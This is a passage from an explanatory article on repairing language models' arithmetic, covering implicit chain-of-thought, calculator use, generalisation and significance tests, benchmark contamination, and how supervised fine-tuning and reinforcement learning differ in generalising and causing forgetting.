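Written steps make an answer slower and more expensive. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to work without them. A model first learns to write out 12 × 34 as 48 + 360 = 408, with the digits of each number reversed:

84 + 063 = 804

Training then removes the working from the left, one token at a time. The model must continue from "4 + 063", then from "+ 063", and eventually give the answer without any working. In the actual experiments, Deng, Choi and Shieber removed several tokens in each pass through the data. Sudden changes made training unstable, so they occasionally removed extra tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage.

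They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 808,000 problems for each length. The table shows how often it got the whole product right:

| Length of both numbers | Answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 digits | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 digits | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 digits | 0% | 99% | 100% |

For nine-digit numbers, the model was about 11 times faster without the steps. For 11-digit numbers, it could not learn to drop all the steps, but a version that still wrote some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as with full steps.

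This is strong evidence that steps can help during training even if the model no longer writes them. But Deng, Choi and Shieber trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so the results don't show whether the model could multiply numbers of other lengths.

### Which repairs extend to longer numbers

| Repair | Training range | Accuracy within that range | Accuracy on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
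| Written partial products (LLaMA-7B) | Products of up to 12 digits | 96.8% for two six-digit numbers | Not tested |
| Reversed answers (10.6 million weights) | Sums of up to three digits | Almost 100% | Failed at four digits when two-digit sums were missing from training |
| One token per number (small GPT-2 models) | Up to 15 significant digits | Almost perfect for basic operations | The format can't hold them exactly |
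| Place labels and repeated layers (small models) | Sums of up to 20 digits | Almost perfect | 99.1% on sums of up to 100 digits |
| Steps removed gradually (GPT-2 Small) | Two nine-digit numbers | 99% | Not tested |

Only the place labels clearly taught models a procedure that works on numbers much longer than those in training, and McLeish and colleagues showed this for addition and subtraction but not for multiplication. The other repairs made models accurate on the lengths they were trained on, which is enough if users need only those lengths.

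Written steps should in principle extend to longer numbers, since the single-digit operations stay the same, but longer numbers require more copying and aligning. The model that turned 8,465 into 846 could add but failed to copy all the digits. Place labels help with the aligning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* similarly argues that written steps only partly help with multiplication because the model still receives the numbers as a single line of text.

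### Calling a calculator

A calculator or a short program can multiply numbers of any practical length exactly, so a developer can train the model to use one. If a user asks for the cost of 592 machines at $392 each, the model has to recognise that this is a multiplication, send 592 × 392 to the calculator, and copy 232,064 into its answer. It can fail at any of these steps.

In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run code, and it usually wrote a short program to find the sum. This removed the carrying errors, and the remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result. To repair those failures, training examples of running code and copying its output would make more sense than more addition examples.

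Calling external code also takes time and can create security risks. In *OccamLLM*, Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues propose a system that does exact arithmetic without generating code, while the model produces a single token.

#### Reading the numbers from inside the model

The Rune project tried to find the calculation in a model's internal activity. *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly* (Posch, 2026) reported that it "sort-of worked" but counted as a failure. The project's own account, Alvaro Videla's *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, shows that one part failed and another worked well.

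Videla trained small classifiers to identify the operation and the numbers in a question from a Llama model's internal activations, without using the question's text. The model's weights stayed fixed. Python then calculated the answer from the classifiers' output. On questions from an existing mathematics dataset, accuracy rose from about 18% for the model alone to 99.2% on division with a remainder, from about 50% to 100% on greatest common divisors, and from about 1% to 98.0% on least common multiples.

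The system also has to stay inactive when a text contains numbers but doesn't ask for a calculation. It did so on all 10,200 test prompts of this kind, such as a story in which a reporter types "144 / 12" into notes about a basketball game.

The failed part was writing the correct result back into the model's internal activity so that it could continue naturally. This was no more accurate than making the right output token more likely, and it disturbed the model's other behaviour more. The successful part is good evidence that a model can represent the right numbers internally and still calculate incorrectly. However, the questions were limited to two whole numbers within a set range, and Videla accepts that reading the numbers from the text and sending them to Python is hard to beat in a product.

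### How accurate current models are

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most current models get over 90% of three-digit multiplication problems right without writing anything down, but that frontier models still cannot do five-digit ones this way.

Written reasoning makes a large difference in multiplication and division. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models from 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, telling them not to use calculators. Almost all the models compared numbers perfectly, and accuracy on addition was also very high. On multiplication and division, models with little or no reasoning did very poorly. Models that reasoned at length did much better but needed 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Some models may have used tools anyway, since the researchers could not see everything the commercial models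 did.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an algebra study unrelated to the CheckList paper with the same main title, reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits. Smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and every model failed at 15. Difficulty also depends on the digits themselves, since zeros make a product easier. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* uses a measure that combines the total number of digits with the number of non-zero digits, and finds that accuracy falls sharply as this measure rises.

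An informal test suggests that progress has been fast. *LLM Mental Math* gives models seven multiplication problems, five times each. In an earlier round, OpenAI's reasoning models solved all but the longest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. But the longest problem is a familiar one, and models may well have seen its answer in training. Random nine-digit numbers would be a much better test.

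When the models that Bie and colleagues tested added numbers without code, their accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Two common mistakes were lining up the numbers incorrectly and making a carrying error next to a column that added up to 9 or 10, where a difference of one determines whether to carry. Together, these mistakes accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

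Many of the carrying errors look like random slips. About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 such columns. If a model had an independent 1% chance of slipping at each one, it would avoid all 15 slips about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵). The positions of the first errors often fitted this pattern closely, though not for every model. A model that fits it may have learned most of the procedure for addition, so a repair should make each step more reliable.

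These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, and *Humanity's First Exam*, which includes results for GPT-6.2 Astra, contains almost no arithmetic. The earlier tests also use bare calculations, while users often ask questions in words. Siuda, Herambourg and Smietanska (2025) gave five chatbots 500 practical problems in areas such as finance and health, and the chatbots got 45% to 63% right. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and calculation mistakes for 33%. The researchers work for Omni Calculator, which has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly, but the breakdown is still useful. A calculator could prevent many of the calculation mistakes, but the model would still have to round the result correctly.

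## Testing whether a repair generalises

Training a model on corrected multiplications usually raises its score on those multiplications. To find out what else the model can now do, a developer can test it on questions that differ more and more from the training examples. The table below shows a series of these tests for a model trained on three-digit products, with invented scores.

| Test | Example | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of first gain |
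|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions | 592 × 392 | 20% | 98% | 78 | 1.00 |
| New numbers, same format | 617 × 284 | 20% | 90% | 70 | 0.90 |
| Reworded questions | "What do you get if you multiply 617 by 284?" | 18% | 84% | 66 | 0.85 |
| Longer numbers | 59,217 × 39,284 | 5% | 9% | 4 | 0.05 |
| Part of a larger task | The bill for 617 chairs at $284 each, less a discount, plus tax | 22% | 35% | 13 | 0.17 |

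The last column divides each gain by the gain on the trained questions. For new numbers, this is 70/78 = 0.90.

This model kept 90% of the gain on products it had never seen, so it did not just memorise answers. It also works with new wording. But it learned something specific to three-digit numbers, as did most of the models that failed at length generalisation.

The low score on bills is harder to interpret. The model usually gets 617 × 284 right when asked directly, so its errors could come from the discount and the tax, or from not applying what it learned about multiplication in a longer problem. The developer can tell which by putting the product, 175,228, into the question. If accuracy rises to 90%, the model can do the other steps, and the training examples should include multiplications inside longer problems. If accuracy stays near 35%, the model has a separate gap in calculating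 the discount or the tax.

Researchers should run the same tests on a control model trained on untargeted data. If training on 1,000 ordinary arithmetic problems also raises the score on bills by 13 points, the gain did not come from targeting multiplication.

### How much of a gain could be chance

If a test has n questions and the model gets a share p of them right, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

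The standard error of a 90% score on 200 questions is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. It is largest at a score of 50%, where it is 3.5 points. The model's true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of its score, so a score of 90% suggests a true accuracy of about 86% to 94%.

When two scores come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For longer numbers, the standard errors are 1.5 points before training and 2.0 after, so the standard error of the difference is 2.5. The 4-point gain is only 1.6 times that, so it could easily be chance. The 13-point gain on bills is 2.9 times its standard error of 4.5, so it is probably real.

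If the developer uses the same 200 questions before and after the repair, it is better to count the answers that changed than to compare only the two scores. A rise from 5% to 9% means the model went from 10 correct answers to 18. It may have gained eight and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, a difference at least this large would then occur less than 1% of the time. If the model instead lost all 10 of its earlier correct answers and gained 18 others, the figure would be about 18%.

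These calculations treat each question as independent evidence. If the 200 questions are ten variations on each of 20 problems, and the model gets either all ten variations of a problem right or all ten wrong, the test is only as informative as 20 questions. The standard error at 90% accuracy is then 6.7 percentage points instead of 2.1.

### New problems of the same kind

GSM8K, a collection of grade school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, became so widely used that researchers suspected that models had been trained on its test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by having people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

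A comparison like this only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. When they asked people to pick the one new problem out of five, people were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The drops were larger for models that assigned a high probability to GSM8K's questions, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

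Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still got more than half of them right. So a lower score on new questions doesn't mean a model has only memorised. In the invented example, the fall from 98% on trained products to 90% on new ones is a sign of some memorising as well as a real improvement.

#### Changing only the names and numbers

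Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and automatically generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not really reason.

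Later work has weakened this conclusion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models, using a statistical method that accounts for the 50 versions of a question being related, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

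Phi-2, one of the eight, no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a short program and leave the calculation to a computer, so its problem seems to have been arithmetic. For just two models, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the drop other than patterns learned in training.

A non-significant result does not rule out a real drop. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a drop of two or three points could go unnoticed. Długosz and colleagues also did not retest the irrelevant sentences, which had caused the largest drops.

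*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four newer models on the same 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98.0% of the original problems right, 96.5% of paraphrased versions and 96.6% of versions with irrelevant sentences (the last two scores give more weight to heavily altered questions). Gemini 2.5 Flash held up about as well, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini dropped from 89.3% to 68.3% when the problems contained irrelevant sentences. Sensitivity to irrelevant details was therefore a weakness of particular models, and stronger ones have largely overcome it.

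All four models did badly when Golsefid rewrote problems to rest on an impossible premise. Three of them, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, pointed out the impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. But all four models noticed missing information more than 90% of the time.

A test of repaired arithmetic should include some questions that have no answer, such as one that asks for the cost of 592 machines without giving a price, because a model trained on thousands of solvable problems may have learned to produce a number whatever the question is. The new questions should also be as hard as the old ones. If the new multiplication problems happen to include many zeros, as in 600 × 200, the repair will look better than it is.

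### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Rewording a question can lower a model's performance much more than changing the numbers in it. The clearest examples come from training models on new facts. Missing facts are not capability gaps, but teaching them to a model makes it easy to see whether it can use what it has memorised.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, used the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google to teach models recent news, details about invented people, and changes to medical guidelines and programming tools. The models trained on questions with short answers, up to 30 times each. These are the results for OpenAI's models, in percent:

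| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: trained questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News: reworded questions | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| News: changed date | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Invented people: trained questions | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Invented people: reworded questions | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| Invented people: comparing two people | 30 | 29 | 39 |
| Renamed programming tools: trained questions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
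| Renamed programming tools: writing code | 18 | 6 | 6 |

In one example, GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch in Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. When the researchers reworded the question slightly, it answered 93. When they kept the original wording but changed the year to a future one, it answered 103, although it should have said that it couldn't know.

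The model could get every training question right without using the year, because each question appeared with only one date. Similarly, if every example in an arithmetic training set is a multiplication, a model can learn to multiply whenever it is given two numbers. To check for this, a developer can ask the repaired model for 592 + 392 and see whether it still answers 984.

Being able to recite a fact also did little to help the model answer questions that depended on it. After training, GPT-4o-mini could give the weight of almost every invented person, but it compared two people correctly only 30% of the time, down from 37% before.

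Google's Gemini 1.5 models learned at most 6% of the new facts, even when the researchers tested them with the exact training questions. Because the models learned so few facts, their low scores on reworded questions are not evidence of poor generalisation.

#### Making memorised facts usable

These failures might suggest that memorising prevents a model from learning anything more useful. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that it can instead be a good first step. They trained models in two phases:

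1. The model memorised pairs of invented names with a meaningless symbol between them, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". The symbol stood for a relation, in this case "mother", but nothing in the text revealed this.
2. The model then trained on ordinary questions about some of the same pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and 100 facts for each of five relations. After the first phase, the model answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. One pass through 50 of the facts, all with the same question wording, raised its accuracy to 76% on wordings it had not seen in training. Training with ten wordings instead of one raised accuracy to 91%. The model also answered questions about facts it had seen only with the symbol, and questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

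Models handled new wordings better when they had memorised the facts more thoroughly. Using facts about books' authors, Wu, Das and colleagues stopped the first phase, memorising, at different points, then gave each model the same second phase. The model scored 35% on new wordings after three passes of memorising, 89% after six and 98% after ten. In the most extreme test, the model reached about 75% after training eight times on a single fact with a single wording.

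The scoring was somewhat lenient, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. But the improvement is too large to be explained by lenient scoring, and the researchers found the same effect in eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

The models in *FineTuneBench* may therefore have stored the facts without learning when to retrieve them. Training them on a few more phrasings of the questions might have fixed that, but nobody has tried this second phase on those models.

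This kind of generalisation has a limit that matters for arithmetic. The second phase taught the model to respond to new ways of asking, but it gave only answers it had already memorised. A model that has memorised 592 × 392 = 232,064 might similarly learn to use that product in a bill or answer the question in German, but it would still have no stored answer for 593 × 392. Rote learning could be more useful for the single-digit products that longer calculations reuse.

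### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whether a repair generalises depends on how developers train on the corrective data. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game in which the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once.

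During training, jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10. In the test, they were worth 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions gave these new values. For example, two jacks, a 3 and an ace make 24 under the training rule as 10 + 10 + 3 + 1, and under the test rule as 11 + 11 + 3 − 1. A model that has memorised the first solution will give the wrong answer under the test rule.

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used the same amount of compute. Under the new rule, the starting model solved 11.5% of the games. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. The gap was larger on a navigation task, where the models trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning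 and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

The title overstates these results. Even after reinforcement learning, the model failed 85% of the card games under the new rule. Reinforcement learning also required supervised fine-tuning first, because the original model's output rambled too much for the program to score, and every attempt without fine-tuning failed. It could not repair a model that had already had too much fine-tuning on the old rule. It worked better when the model could revise its answer several times after feedback. With only one attempt per game, the gain under the new rule was about half a point.

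#### Varied instructions and written steps

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the comparison to find out what supervised fine-tuning had taught the models. They suspected that the models ignored the rule because it had been the same in every training example. To check, they told Llama-3.1-8B that face cards were worth 5 but scored its answers as if they were still worth 10. It succeeded 68% of the time, almost as often as in the ordinary game, so it could still play but had stopped using the stated rule.

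They then tried changing the training data. In some versions, the value of face cards varied from one example to the next. In others, the examples included written steps. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Training | Face cards worth 10, as in training | All worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 | Some cards from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
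| Answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Written steps | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| Written steps, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Varying the rules helped when face cards were worth 5, but barely helped on Chu and colleagues' test, where they were worth 11, 12 and 13. Those values are higher than any in the training games, so the model had to do new arithmetic as well as read the rule. Written steps helped much more on that test.

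But varied data helped more than written steps in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained on answers alone succeeded 98% of the time with the usual commands but never when Lin and colleagues renamed them. Varying the command names in training raised its success with new names to between 84% and 92%, while adding written steps without varying the names raised it to between 22% and 80%. So the training data should vary whatever will change when the model is used, and it should include written steps if the questions will get harder.

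This is strong evidence that supervised fine-tuning can generalise. However, the written steps came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same games with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. The result therefore shows that a model can learn from such solutions without undergoing reinforcement learning itself, but not that reinforcement learning is unnecessary altogether. The researchers also used the test results to choose which version of each model to report, so all the scores are probably a little high.

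#### Longer training and more solutions

Supervised fine-tuning can also look worse than it is if developers stop training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions. The model's scores in other subjects often fell at first, then rose above their starting level.

For the same number of training steps, repeating a small set of problems helped more than going through a larger set once. On a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 44.1% before this training, 46.8% after one pass through all 20,000 problems, and 59.9% after eight passes through 2,500 of them. Eight passes through the full set raised the score to 63.3% but required far more computing.

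Ren and colleagues also trained models on written solutions to Countdown, another game about combining numbers to reach a target. This raised Qwen3-14B's score on 500 competition mathematics problems from 77.8% to 91.5%, and its score on the science test from 44.1% to 53.0%. The model may have learned habits such as checking its work and trying a different approach when stuck, since an arithmetic game can't have taught it science. An older model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained less than one point on the mathematics problems from the same data, so a model may need to be fairly strong already to benefit.

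Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the usual comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is unfair. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at every problem, while supervised fine-tuning normally used one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning came close when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000. It matched reinforcement learning when they added 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of them still contained useful steps.

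The best data again came mostly from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Training on a mixture of 90% solutions from that model and 10% from a larger one worked better than reinforcement learning itself.

Some of the gains on other subjects may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give. One fine-tuned model scored 1.1%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to recognise its answers. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7%, perhaps partly by teaching the model to answer in the expected form.

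#### What remains of the claim

Supervised fine-tuning does not always lead to memorising, but Chu and colleagues' finding does hold for a common kind of training, where the examples contain only answers and the instructions never change. Lin and colleagues saw the same collapse before they changed their data. Many simple repairs use this kind of training, such as fine-tuning a model on lines like 592 × 392 = 232,064.

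Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, because the model writes its own steps and training favours the ones that work. Developers who use supervised fine-tuning have to get good steps from another source. In arithmetic, a program can write them, so the advantage is smaller than in most subjects.

Many developers use both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about how well they combine. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites findings that starting with supervised fine-tuning helps weak models but can hold back strong ones. It also cites researchers who traced the apparent advantage of some more complicated methods to bugs in the training software. Once they fixed the bugs, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best.

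### Contamination

All these tests assume that the developer knows which questions are in the model's training data. If the data is contaminated, it already contains some of the questions that the developer believes are new.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. It has 500 tasks based on problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes hidden checks. The reports and the programmers' original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

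In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. Students who have seen them may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who have not.

OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. Gemini could do this for one task when given only its identification number.

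Contamination also helped models pass checks that should have been impossible. One task required a setting named "edit_only", which the problem report never mentioned. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the project's release notes. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI had experts examine 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. They found serious faults, such as checks that rejected correct solutions, in about 82 of them (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the full test. When a test has many such faults, a rising score can be a sign of contamination, because a model that knows the expected fix can pass where a better programmer without that knowledge would fail. These findings prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how many points the models gained from it.

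A good replacement is difficult to find. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

In arithmetic, a developer can avoid contamination by generating new questions just before the test and excluding any pair of numbers that appears in the training data, in either order.

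A test can also lose its value even if none of its questions enter the training data. If a developer runs the same 200 questions after every attempted repair and keeps the version with the best score, some of the improvement in score will be luck. The developer needs to test the final version on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### Correct answers to famous questions

People often test new models on questions that earlier models got wrong, such as whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A correct answer is weak evidence of a repair, because the developer may have trained the model on that exact question, as Rabe and colleagues suspect happened with counting the r's in "strawberry". An older model might also have answered correctly most of the time, since people share only the failures.

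A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such an answer adds. Suppose there is an even chance that the new model has learned to compare decimals. If it has, it answers the famous question correctly 95% of the time. If it hasn't, it still does so 80% of the time, because it remembers the answer. After a correct answer, the probability that it has learned the skill is:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

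The correct answer raises the probability that the model learned the skill only from 50% to 54%. If the tester instead asks a new question, which a model without the skill would get right only 20% of the time, a correct answer raises the probability from 50% to 83%. A wrong answer to the famous question would lower the probability from 50% to 20%, because a model should get that question right whether it learned the skill or only the answer.

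The new questions need to include some that a shortcut learned in training would get right and some that it would get wrong. For example, a model trained to compare 9.11 and 9.9 may have learned that the number with fewer digits is larger. It would then correctly say that 8.7 is larger than 8.12, but wrongly say that 7.3 is larger than 7.45.

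## What a repair can damage

A repair that works on new multiplication problems can still make the model worse at something else, because the model also uses its multiplication weights for other tasks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also helped the model predict the year of a journal citation.

The gradients that developers use to choose training examples also explain how a repair can do harm. A training step on multiplication raises the model's loss on translation if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. Because the training data contains no translation, nothing corrects these increases, and they can add up over thousands of steps. Damage isn't inevitable, since the two gradients may be unrelated or point the same way. In the grammar experiments by Renduchintala and Bhatia,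 a 1% share of targeted text generally didn't lower overall scores.

Forgetting, over-correction and changes in character need different tests. Over-correction means the new behaviour appears where it doesn't belong, such as when a model trained on multiplication multiplies numbers it should add. A change in character affects how the model treats people across many subjects, including how readily it flatters them or gives them harmful advice.

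### Forgetting

Jelassi and colleagues saw a model lose the ability to do short multiplications after fine-tuning on long ones, but training on arithmetic can also damage abilities unrelated to numbers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general knowledge questions, or playing the number game Countdown. They used either supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger Llama model or reinforcement learning with GRPO. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

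| Trained task and method | Llama 3.1 8B: gain | Llama 3.1 8B: loss elsewhere | Qwen 2.5 7B: gain | Qwen 2.5 7B: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Instructions, reinforcement | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Knowledge, supervised | 11.1 | 38.5 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Knowledge, reinforcement | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown, supervised | 25.5 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
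| Countdown, reinforcement | 60.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, both models lost more on the other tests than they gained on the game. The training also made them much worse at conversation. A judge preferred Llama's replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 0.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

The model probably retained some of what it had learned about conversation after training on ten thousand number puzzles, but it may have started to treat every message as a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored lost abilities. Still, users don't benefit from an ability while the model isn't using it.

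When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the models forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning more fairly. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning made similar gains but lowered benchmark scores, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

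Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task move from the original model's answers. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over questions from the new task:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible answers.

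Suppose the original model answers 592 × 392 with "232,064" 45% of the time, with "232064" 5% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Two repairs both raise accuracy to 90%. The first keeps the model's preference for the comma, using it in 81% of answers and omitting it in 9%, while the second reverses those two figures. If both spread the remaining 10% over the wrong answers in the original proportions, the KL divergence is 0.51 for the first repair and 1.39 for the second, so the second changes the model much more for the same accuracy.

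Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behavior because it trains on answers the model already gives with some probability. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever the examples contain, including their style.

To test this explanation with many more training runs, Shenfeld and colleagues built a tiny network that labelled pictures of digits and clothes. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, and checked how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. The researchers also calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting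 than reinforcement learning did. This result is the paper's best evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the training method.

In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift disrupts old abilities, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

#### Later challenges

Chen and colleagues agree that training a model on its own answers protects it, but they found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In a small Llama model, reinforcement learning on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning on instructions produced a smaller divergence of 61.1 and a loss of 26.2 points. A developer therefore can't set one safe limit on divergence for every repair.

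The same inconsistency appears in two other papers. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another, although each correlation is based on only six results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a clear link between divergence and forgetting for a method that trains by trying random changes to the weights, but not for GRPO.

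Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget a great deal when they learn several tasks in a row. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets!*, trained models that read both images and text on five tasks, from medical questions to financial charts. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights averaged 59.3% when tested on each task right after training on it, and 48.5% on the same tasks after training on all five. With supervised fine-tuning, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting, but a developer who makes one repair after another could not rely on it to prevent damage.

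Luo and colleagues argue that the relevant distance is the one on old tasks, and prove a limit on how much accuracy can fall:

fall in accuracy ≤ √(H × D / 2)

H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The limit is very loose: with answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of only 0.0002 per token still allows a fall of 32 percentage points. The argument is more useful as a warning that a model can stay close to its original answers on multiplication while drifting on translation.

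### Over-correction

Some repairs described earlier changed more than they were meant to. Liu, Schwartz and Smith trained models on passages with a misleading last sentence, and the models probably learned to ignore the last sentence of any passage. After GPT-4o learned the temperature at one baseball game, it gave the same temperature for a game in a future year.

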